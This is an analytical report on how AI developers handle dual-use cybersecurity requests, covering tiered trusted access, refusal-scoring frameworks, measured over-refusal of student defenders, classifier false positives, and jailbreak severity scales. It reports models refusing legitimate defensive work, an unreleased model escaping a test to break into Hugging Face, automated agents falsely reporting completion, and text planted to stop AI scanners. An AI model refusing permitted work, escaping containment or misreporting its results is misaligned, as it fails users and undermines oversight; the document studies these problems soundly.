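In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels.

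| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard safeguards | General use and ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, analyzing malware, checking that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger verification and more control over the account | Authorized penetration testing and similar specialized work |

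OpenAI illustrated the levels with a request for working code that demonstrates a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. At the default level, the system flags the request, or the model declines to write an exploit and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a website uses an affected version. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

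The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. The model with Trusted Access declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and reports that it has broken into a test server. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The user's status therefore accounts for most of the difference between the answers.

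The example also shows that an identity check doesn't establish whether a user has permission to test a particular system. The second request names a website but includes no evidence that its owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI relies on other controls for this, including limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. It acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission. Otherwise, an honest, verified penetration tester who mistypes a web address could attack the wrong company.

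A verified account is also worth stealing, just as a support technician's password was in one incident Huntress handled. From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant login protection. It also warned that it might restrict these models for customers whose data it does not keep, because it would be less likely to notice misuse.

OpenAI expected to broaden access as its checks improved and to release more capable cybersecurity models. The three levels therefore describe its policy in May 2026, and OpenAI may divide the work differently for later models.

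### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved organizations certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. Organizations that already used Opus 4.8 through the program can also get Opus 5 this way, but the program does not include Opus 5.5. A security team that wants fewer restrictions may therefore have to use an older model.

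In September Anthropic said it would soon add Mythos models to the program, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that organizations could apply for Mythos through it by November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For approved organizations, the program partly provides the controls that Anthropic was waiting for when it decided to block high-risk dual use on Fable 5.

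### Scoring what a request would do

Most users have not passed an identity check, and developers still have to decide what help to give them. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) proposed basing this decision on the technical content of the request. Most of them work at the AI security company Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

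Researchers gave three leading models the same request with and without an openly malicious statement in front of it. The request included the login details for a company's cloud storage and asked the model to find files whose names suggest passwords, download them and delete the last day's activity logs. All three models complied with the request alone but refused when the malicious statement was added. The requested action was identical, so the models were apparently responding to the stated purpose. A single pair of requests isn't enough to establish how common this is, but it clearly illustrates the problem with relying on what users say about themselves.

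Linder and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to write harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and to score them on a set of parameters, ignoring any stated intent. The experts then looked for requests that had the same scores but seemed to deserve different decisions, and added or changed parameters until they found no more obvious cases. They ended up with five. The last column of this table gives their scores for the cloud storage request.

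| Parameter | What it measures | Cloud storage request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Low |

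The first three parameters give a rough estimate of what an attacker would gain, which can be written as

**added harm = increase in the chance that the attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds**

Offensive risk covers the harm. The increase in the chance of success depends on how much of the attack the model performs and how much expertise the attacker would otherwise need. For example, an answer that raises the chance of a $1 million theft from 10% to 15% adds $50,000 of expected harm. Linder and colleagues use categories instead of figures like these because nobody could reliably estimate them for each request.

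The value to defenders depends mainly on how much each answer helps them and how often they ask for it. Technical complexity matters here too, since a sophisticated answer can help a small company that has no security expert. Complexity can therefore be a reason either to refuse a request or to answer it.

Linder and colleagues offer three example policies for combining the scores but don't recommend a particular approach. Each policy is a series of yes-or-no questions about the parameters. The most restrictive one allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse the cloud storage request, but also some useful work.

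| Request | Permissive policy | Stricter policy | Most restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the settings that direct a company's web and email traffic, and suggest protections | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Stop a monitoring system from raising alarms about traffic to certain addresses | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The first request would help an attacker very little, but the experts rated its offensive risk medium, which is enough for refusal under the most restrictive policy. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy will certainly block many legitimate requests. The second request could come from an administrator tired of false alarms or from a thief preparing to copy files at night, and the two less restrictive policies produce different decisions on it.

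The method works better than a list of attack techniques in some cases. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on a Cisco network device and the other on Windows. Standard catalogs put both in the same class, but the experts rated the Cisco request riskier because it takes more expertise and the device is less likely to detect an intruder, while many ordinary Windows programs start when someone logs in.

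One important missing parameter is how often attackers make a request. The threshold formula requires the probability that a request is harmful, which depends on how many attackers and how many defenders make it. If 1,000 defenders and 10 attackers make a request, about 1% of the requests are harmful. If the number of attackers rises to 1,000, the share is 50%, although the frequency of legitimate use hasn't changed. Linder and colleagues suggest adding the frequency of illegitimate use in future work and accept that the ratio of legitimate to illegitimate use may matter more.

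Linder and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Experts scored the requests by hand, and the team did not build a system to automate the scoring. The experts also disagreed at times, for example about how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows networks store users' passwords. Their estimates of how often defenders make a request were especially subjective, because they depended on where each expert had worked. The method also scores each request separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests that each contribute little. The team therefore considers the method necessary but not sufficient, and wants developers to also monitor longer patterns of use.

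### Checking who is asking

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argued that content alone can never settle how to handle a dual-use request. A system can try to infer the user's circumstances from the conversation, but the user can invent them. Wybitul proposed that developers instead obtain information that is hard to fake, such as proof that the user works at a recognized research institution.

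In the proposed system, the developer first defines risk categories, such as advanced virology or advanced cybersecurity. A classifier then determines whether the model's answer belongs to one of them. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the credentials that the category requires. Everyday questions would need no credentials, and the system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

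Wybitul also suggested a graduated response. When the classifier is confident that an answer falls into a restricted category, the system refuses and explains which credentials the user needs. In borderline cases it answers but keeps more detailed records for later review. Antivirus vendors have a similar choice between blocking a program and logging it. The graduated response would spare some harmless users a refusal, but reviewing a dangerous answer later cannot undo it, so the method suits only categories in which a single miss does limited damage.

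For the classifier, Wybitul sketched a model in which a small part would learn most of the specialized knowledge in a category, and the system would check the user's credentials whenever that part became active. Building the check into the model could avoid a weakness of separate classifiers, which may be less capable than the models they monitor and fail to interpret some answers. However, the idea was theoretical, and Wybitul noted that nobody had shown it would work in large models.

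The two proposals disagree less than their titles suggest. Both reject basing the decision on stated intent. Wybitul's proposal still needs a classifier to judge content, and Linder and colleagues suggest looser limits for verified users. OpenAI's program already combines the two approaches, giving verified defenders more help while still blocking them from stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

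"Solve" is too strong a word for what access controls can do, because an institution can confirm that somebody works there but not what that person plans to do with an answer. The proposal also favors people with an employer who can vouch for them. NirSoft's developer, for example, might have had trouble meeting a requirement for institutional verification. OpenAI's program partly avoids this problem by verifying individuals as well as organizations. Wybitul acknowledged that unequal access, privacy risks and false alarms would be drawbacks of the system, and left the choice of credentials to future work with researchers, companies and governments.

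## Legitimate security work that models refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI have described what their systems should block, but those rules don't show how often the systems refuse requests from defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this using only defenders' requests.

Researchers at the AI company Scale AI analyzed 2,390 exchanges between students and AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students wanted help with tasks such as analyzing malware, configuring firewalls and reading logs. Since the contest authorized this work, the researchers treated every refusal as a failure to help a legitimate user.

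That is a fair measure of how much refusals hinder defenders, but a refusal can hinder a defender and still be reasonable. One request was for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. It was for a competition tryout, but an intruder could use the same program.

The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. All three date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them.

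| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About finding vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| About responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues do not make clear whether all three models received the same requests, so different requests might explain some of the gap between Claude and Llama. The figures for individual tasks may also be based on few requests. For example, seven refusals out of 16 would produce the 43.8%.

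### How the researchers counted refusals

The researchers used software that counted a response as a refusal if it contained at least one telltale phrase. It counted flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers together. To check the software, three of the researchers labeled 200 responses. The software matched their majority label 80% of the time, but it counted 50% of the responses as refusals, compared with 35% for the researchers. Those figures imply that it wrongly counted 35 responses as refusals and missed five real ones.

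Some of the phrases could easily cause such mistakes. "I'm unable to" matches a response that begins "I'm unable to access your server" and then explains how to secure it. "Potentially malicious" is a normal description of a suspicious file. Answers like these seem most likely in system hardening and malware analysis, so the software may have overestimated the two highest rates in the study.

Campbell and colleagues consider their rates upper bounds for this reason, but the overall rate could be about right. The software counted half of the checked responses as refusals but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample overrepresented them. If the researchers checked 100 responses that the software counted as refusals and 100 that it didn't, the same error rates would mean that it wrongly counted about 102 responses in the full set as refusals and missed about 105 actual refusals. These errors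 nearly cancel out overall, but they may not within a single type of task.

### Keywords and meaning

Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. These figures compare different requests, not two wordings of the same request, although the researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. People who write "payload" are more likely to be asking about malware, so the word itself may not have caused the refusal.

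Keywords also account for only a small share of the refusals. Based on the percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a keyword, and roughly 250 of the 291 refused requests had none.

In another test that supports this, the researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each program by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A program that used keywords and statements of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings, which represent a request's overall meaning as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The researchers concluded that models react to how closely a request's meaning resembles harmful material.

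That is more convincing than the simpler account in Campbell's summary for general readers, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), which blames "surface-level lexical cues". But embeddings also reflect a request's topic and style, so the test doesn't show which part of it led to the refusal.

### Why stating authorization seemed to backfire

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, using phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of requests without such phrases. Campbell and colleagues had expected these explanations to make models more helpful. They suggest that a justification may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or that models may have learned that people trying to trick them often claim to be security researchers.

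If the second explanation is right, the habit may be reasonable outside a competition. Suppose defenders send 900 requests and claim authorization in 10% of them, while attackers send 100 and claim it in 60%.

| | From defenders | From attackers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authorization | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| Makes no claim | 810 | 40 | 4.7% |

With these numbers, a claim of authorization makes a request much more suspicious, even though most people who make the claim are honest. Every claim in the competition was true, so the extra suspicion could only produce false alarms.

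The difference may also come partly from the requests themselves, since people probably explain themselves more when they ask for something alarming. The researchers' list of authorization phrases was also broad. It included "pentest", which suggests an attack, and "defender", which is also the name of Microsoft's antivirus product, so a question about turning off Defender could count as a statement of authorization.

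To separate the effect of the wording from that of the task, the researchers had a language model remove the authorization phrases and keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is the best evidence that the wording matters, but the drop is only about ten responses. Models can also answer the same request differently on different attempts, so some of the refusals might have disappeared if the original wording had been run again, and the researchers do not report doing this.

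Models refused 50% of requests that contained both a keyword and a statement of authorization. This is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because the published percentages are consistent with a group of only ten requests.

Campbell adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that had already happened, but not if the request also contained attack-related words or claimed authorization. He wants developers to have the system verify authorization instead of treating it as text that anyone can type. OpenAI's identity checks do part of this.

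### Refusals by Fable 5

The 2024 results are a poor guide to Fable 5, because separate classifiers do much of its blocking. But Anthropic classes several of the tasks that the older models often refused, including incident response and defensive configuration, as benign and wants its classifiers to allow them.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside evaluators who tested Fable 5 in June 2026, before its temporary withdrawal. The table lists these results beside Anthropic's launch figure.

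| Source of the figure | How often Fable 5 refused or fell back |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's early usage data | Less than 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis, on a general index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, on biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% of questions |

These rates are not error rates, because a cybersecurity test may include requests for a working exploit, which the classifiers are supposed to block. In Anthropic's own tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, as intended. The outside figures do show how much the rate depends on the subject.

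Anthropic's low rate and Vals AI's high one can both be true, because most sessions have nothing to do with security and each session counts once, however many requests it contains. Suppose 30 of 1,000 sessions belong to security professionals, who make 20 requests per session and have half of them blocked. Their 300 blocked requests would affect only 3% of all sessions.

| | Sessions | With a fallback | Requests | Blocked |
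|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 30 | 30 (100%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 970 | 10 (1%) | 9,700 | 10 (0.1%) |
| All users | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 10,300 | 310 (3%) |

The developer could accurately report fallbacks in 4% of sessions while every security professional ran into them all day. A company deciding whether to use the model for security work needs the figure in the first row, but Anthropic has published only an equivalent of the figure in the last row.

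Neither rate reflects how one mistaken block can lower the quality of many later answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with the weaker Opus model after a block until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again.

### What users complained about

Some complaints about Fable 5 resemble the keyword problem in the competition. According to *False Positives*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, developers reported blocks or fallbacks when their files or prompts contained words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". These words are common in programming. In Rust, "unsafe" marks code that bypasses some memory checks, and a hook is a place where one program can attach its own code to another. One developer could not get Fable 5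 to look for unused code without a switch to Opus.

Other complaints are harder to trace to a word in the request. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, a disease modeler, had nearly every session switch to Opus on the first message, even when he typed only "hello!". He said the model had not yet read any files. The classifiers also check a user's stored memory, so notes about his work might have triggered them, but that is a guess. Another user complained that Fable 5 would not help edit a résumé for an application security architect.

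These reports are good evidence that the mistakes happened, but not of how common they were, because people rarely report requests that worked. Anthropic largely accepted the criticism. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

Anthropic may also have lost some business because of the mistakes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company presumably benefits when customers use several developers' models, but he was also in a good position to notice customers leaving a particular developer.

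### When refusals slow down an investigation

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the burden of these refusals a "safety penalty". It argues that the penalty falls mainly on defenders, since an attacker can use a model with fewer restrictions or remove a model's safety training. When a commercial model refuses, a security team that relies on it has to do the work by hand and may lose time during an attack.

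Its main example is an incident from July 2026, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), but the switch delayed its response to the break-in. Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, and most companies would find it harder.

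The example is strong because investigating a break-in is clearly defensive. But Talos does not name the model that refused, estimate the length of the delay, or give a refusal rate for security teams in general. The competition study also does not establish how much refusals hurt the students. Campbell and colleagues describe a method for comparing each team's refusal rate with its score but do not report the result.

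It is also only partly true that attackers can get around a restriction by switching models. Restricting one model achieves little if another offers equally good help, and Talos thinks that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But Anthropic's strictest safeguards are meant to limit access to abilities that other models lack, so an attacker who switches to an unrestricted model loses those abilities.

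Talos recommends that security teams measure how often models refuse their requests and keep an alternative ready. They could run a model on their own machines, rent computing power for a model they choose, or share one with other companies in their industry. They could also install a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to an unrestricted model. This would be convenient in an emergency, but the unrestricted model would also answer requests that the first model was right to refuse, including those from a dishonest employee.

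Refusals matter more when software works without a person watching. A student can reword a blocked request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defender might fail silently and report that it had finished. Developers can reduce that risk by setting up their programs to retry with another model. According to Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, programs that connect directly to the model can do this, and the refusals they receive state a category. ESET has found that attackers also exploit refusals, planting text in malicious files to make over-cautious AI code scanners stop reading.

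### Reducing the mistakes

The largest reported improvement has been in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier that blocked them. Its staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on the revised rules. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Fallbacks to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. People can now ask about symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

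Anthropic described the 85% in August as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks, and in September as the drop in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is closer to a false-alarm rate, but neither includes the number of mistaken blocks before or after the change.

| Change | Reported reduction | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| New biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% | Biology fallbacks |
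| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology | Blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The November figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), which also reports that total blocks fell by about 55% and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If nearly all blocks were in these two subjects, the three percentages imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

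Two successive cuts of 60% would reduce 100 cybersecurity blocks to 40 and then to 16. This is a rough guide because Anthropic measured the second cut across more products than the first. The starting point for the September comparison may also have been unusually high, because Fable 5's previous safeguards probably included the stricter classifier that Anthropic added in July. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from undoing that change.

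Mistaken blocks can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some requests blocked before the model starts to answer, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It exempts cybersecurity, where false positives are more common, but still charges for cybersecurity requests blocked after the answer has started. If an agent sends Fable 5.1 a program of 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text by which Anthropic bills) at $10 per million, a block at that stage costs the customer $2 for the input, plus the cost of whatever the model had written. An answer from Opus costs extra whether the block comes before or after the model starts to answer. The billing rule doesn't show how often security teams pay for mistaken blocks.

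### The missing test

Independent laboratories regularly test antivirus products for false alarms, but AI users have no equivalent tests. The competition study tested models from 2024 only once, the evaluators in June 2026 did not separate mistaken blocks from intended ones, and the figures for later improvements come from Anthropic itself.

A useful test would put the same legitimate security requests to every leading model and repeat them after each major change. People would judge the answers, since phrase matching makes too many errors. Each request would be run several times, in more than one wording, with and without a true statement of authorization. The test should also include harmful requests, or a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

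Outside testers of Fable 5 had to search Claude Code's logs to find out which model they were grading, because the switch to Opus appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to send its private questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable without that retention. Testers would still need to repeat their tests, because Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model's name. A biology test of Fable 5 in June would have been badly out of date by the end of August.

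## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Antivirus vendors have to face independent false-alarm tests, and it is tempting to conclude that AI developers should too. The reasoning behind this is an argument by analogy:

1. Antivirus scanners and AI safeguards both judge things whose function does not settle whether they will do harm.
2. Neither can observe a user's purpose directly.
3. Both make two kinds of error, and each kind costs somebody something.
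4. Some practices helped antivirus vendors cope with these problems.
5. So the same practices should help AI developers.

The first three premises are well supported. BlackBerry's *What Constitutes a False Positive* (2017) examines Microsoft's remote-control tool PsExec. PsExec is legitimate, but attackers know it is useful, so BlackBerry labeled it a potentially unwanted program. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* makes the same point about Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. It treats requests to AI models as the same kind of problem.

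The step to the conclusion is weaker. A practice that worked for antivirus scanners carries over to AI refusals only if it worked for a reason that applies to both.

Other writers have applied lessons from computer security to AI, but not lessons from grayware. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for unknown software flaws. One of its lessons resembles G DATA's rule about programs that behave well only on a test machine, but the paper's concern is that the AI model might do this, whereas a refusal policy is mostly concerned with the user. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on the security industry's two decades of learning to score the severity of software flaws. Neither discusses how vendors label unwanted programs or handle false alarms about dual-use tools. The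 argument above is therefore an inference from two separate histories, and nobody has yet published a criticism of it. At least five differences between classifying grayware and refusing AI requests could undermine it.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

An antivirus customer is usually the person whom malware would hurt. ITPro's *Block viruses by all means, but leave the ethics to me* describes a reader, Graham Marriott, whose ESET scanner flagged a commercial program for updating drivers. The columnist found that ESET flagged a whole range of system tools, and objected to a scanner making that choice for its user. The complaint is reasonable, because if Marriott overrides the scanner and the program turns out to be worthless, most of the harm falls on him.

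Unlike an antivirus user, someone who asks an AI model for an exploit may not be the person it harms. A refusal is a loss to them, but if they are a thief, the answer does them no harm and their victim a great deal. Their own C_miss in the threshold formula is then zero, so they would override every block. An "answer anyway" button would therefore stop only honest people who hesitated to press it.

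Stalkerware is the closest antivirus parallel to AI refusals, because the person who installs it wants it and someone else is harmed. Vendors could warn the person who carries the phone. An AI developer can rarely warn the target of a planned break-in, who isn't part of the conversation. Anthropic instead lists writing stalkerware as a prohibited use, which the user can't override.

A company's administrator can override a scanner for hundreds of employees, who also share the risk. This works because the administrator is accountable for the decision. The closest AI equivalent is trusted access, which is also safer when it is narrow. Kaspersky's customers are safer when they exclude one program from scanning than when they exclude every remote-control tool. Similarly, a tester hired by one client needs permission to attack that client's systems, not a general license for penetration testing.

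*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) considers third parties more directly, proposing that agents should refuse partly based on where they are acting and should never help with offensive work in government, healthcare, power grid or transportation settings. This rule protects people who never agreed to the risk, but agents following it would also refuse to help a penetration tester hired by a hospital. The paper assumes that nobody can reliably verify authorization.

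### Answers made to order

A program file stays the same until someone changes it. A scanner that misses it today can check it again next week with better signatures, and a verdict on one copy applies to every identical copy. An AI model writes each answer for one request, and nobody can quarantine an answer that the user has already read.

AI developers have one advantage over antivirus vendors, which is that a model can give part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a training method from OpenAI, points out that an answer about biology or cybersecurity may be safe in outline but dangerous in full detail. OpenAI trained its models to judge the answer instead of the intent that a request implies, and to give the permissible part. According to the paper, this made answers to dual-use requests safer. A scanner cannot allow only the safe part of a program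 like Radmin. The nearest antivirus equivalent was when volunteers replaced the WinRing0 driver with a more limited one, which took them months.

Linder and colleagues suggest letting a model explain an action but not carry it out, another option that scanners lack. This should work well for tasks like deleting logs, where the instructions are easy to find, but it works less well for exploits, because writing the code is often the hard part.

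The flexibility also helps attackers, who can spread a task over several requests. Irregular notes that a port scanner, which looks for ways into a computer, combines a script that counts through a list with code that connects to a given port. Neither half looks suspicious on its own. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's models, as a real attack in which individual requests contributed little but together contributed a lot.

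Suppose one user in 100 is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as a defender to make each of five requests.

| Requests considered together | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

A developer that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should block a request when the probability that the user is an attacker exceeds 9.1%. It would allow all five requests if it judged each one alone, but would block the third if it judged them together. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent. In practice, a defender who makes the first request is also more likely to make the second, so suspicion would grow more slowly. An attacker could also spread the requests across five accounts to keep them from being judged together.

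Behavioral detection in a scanner works similarly, since it can add up a program's actions after it starts. But the scanner can monitor the whole sequence on one machine, while an AI developer may see only the part of an attack that someone asked for help with.

### What an attacker could get elsewhere

If Defender deletes a password recovery tool, a thief can usually download another. The detection is still worthwhile, because the scanner only has to keep the tool off one customer's computer. A refusal is supposed to make an attack harder anywhere, so its value depends on how easily the attacker can get the same help from other models or search engines.

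In 2023 this was a good argument against strict refusals. *Code Llama* (2023), which introduced Meta's programming model, quotes a red teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its faults) who thought advanced malware was beyond the language models of the time. Scripts and finished programs were already available on public websites and hacking forums, and writing the code was not usually what held attackers back. If that was right, refusing to write malware protected very few people.

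That assumption is no longer safe. Pogorelec reports that in an Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. The difference is about 150 flaws, so the weaker model could find most of what the stronger one did, and all of these flaws were already public. Anthropic also says an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found, which is better evidence that Mythos offers something new.

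Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes existing tools into account. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to use.

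Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. The company imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates it as severe. It gives a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw a severity level of zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

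Antivirus vendors have no real precedent for weighing what an attacker could get elsewhere. A vendor would be foolish to stop flagging a banking Trojan because thieves could easily get a different one. But it makes sense to consider the alternatives when deciding whether an AI should refuse a request, because the added harm depends on how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of success.

One weakness of the measure is that it can excuse every developer at once. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its model gives attackers nothing the other two don't, even though the three releases together have given attackers a new ability. A fairer baseline would be the tools that existed before any of the three models came out.

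A low score also doesn't rule out harm. An attacker can still use Log4Shell against a company that never patched it. Irregular suggests refusing to write exploits for newly public flaws but allowing them for older ones that most systems should have fixed. That rule is based on how many victims remain rather than how many tools exist. The two can differ, since a flaw in hospital equipment might be well known for years before anyone can replace the machines.

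The baseline also moves quickly. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) estimated that the best Chinese models, whose weights are public, had historically lagged the leading closed models by about six months to a year, and noted that some recent ones were already competitive on certain tasks. A limit on an ability that only one model has may therefore delay attackers by months. The delay can help a lot if defenders use it to repair their systems, but delaying criminals is a different goal from permanently keeping the ability from them.

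Governments have not adopted such a measure. In June 2026, the United States restricted Fable 5 over flaws that Anthropic said weaker models could also find. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak justified action.

### What a developer knows about its users

An antivirus vendor usually knows nothing about the person who sent a file to its customer, but an AI developer can examine a user's account and earlier requests and ask for proof of identity. Irregular suggests treating a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques differently from someone with a long record of defensive research.

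This makes the second premise less true of AI than of antivirus software. The developer still can't observe a user's purpose, but it can collect better evidence than a scanner gets from a file. It can also respond in more ways, of which Irregular lists five: allow the request, allow it and monitor, allow it after verification, refuse and monitor, or refuse. Monitoring refused requests is useful because an attacker who repeatedly rewords one leaves a record. Malware authors can test their programs against a scanner on their own machines, and the vendor may never find out.

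These advantages have a price in privacy, and they disappear if someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it without an account.

### Rare disasters

Vendors learned most of what they know about false alarms from harm that was common and limited. The threshold formula can give very different results when a few misses are far worse than the rest. Linder and colleagues argue that cyberattacks fit this pattern, with a small share of attacks doing a disproportionate share of the damage.

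Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 misses are as bad as one false alarm, and the remaining miss is 100,000 times as bad. The average miss is then about 101 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold for blocking falls from 50% to about 1%. If the disaster occurs once in 10,000 misses instead, the average miss is about 11 times as bad and the threshold is 8.3%. A developer would have to watch thousands of harmful requests succeed to learn which rate was right, and by then the disaster might have happened.

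Someone could use the same arithmetic to justify blocking anything by imagining a large enough disaster, so a developer should have to explain how the answer could plausibly lead to one. Anthropic did this for biology. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, with abilities they could not find elsewhere. That is a good reason to block some advanced questions about viruses. It did not require blocking questions about lab results, which Anthropic blocked mainly because its first classifier was too crude to tell the two apart.

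### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Verdict | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | Transfers | Very little |
| Notice | Transfers | Very little |
| Published criteria | Transfers with changes | Keep the exact boundary private |
| Appeal | Transfers with changes | Correct a rule or an account, not one request |
| Independent false-alarm tests | Transfers with changes | Date and repeat every result |
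| Context over keywords | Transfers with changes | Use context that the user cannot simply type |
| Owner's override | Fails | Tie permission to a verified user and task |

Separate labels would help because a blocked request for ransomware is very different from a blocked request in the safety margin. The single label "cybersecurity" covers both, much as a scanner's "Trojan" label covers both Radmin and actual malware. A "borderline" label would show an attacker that a small change in wording might work, but the attacker would gain little because requests in the safety margin are mostly harmless.

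Notifying users is, if anything, more important for AI, since a user can often see that a program has vanished but may not recognize a deliberately worse answer. Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Notifying users does help attackers learn where the limits are, but AI developers can accept that risk more easily than antivirus vendors because they can watch people probing and suspend their accounts.

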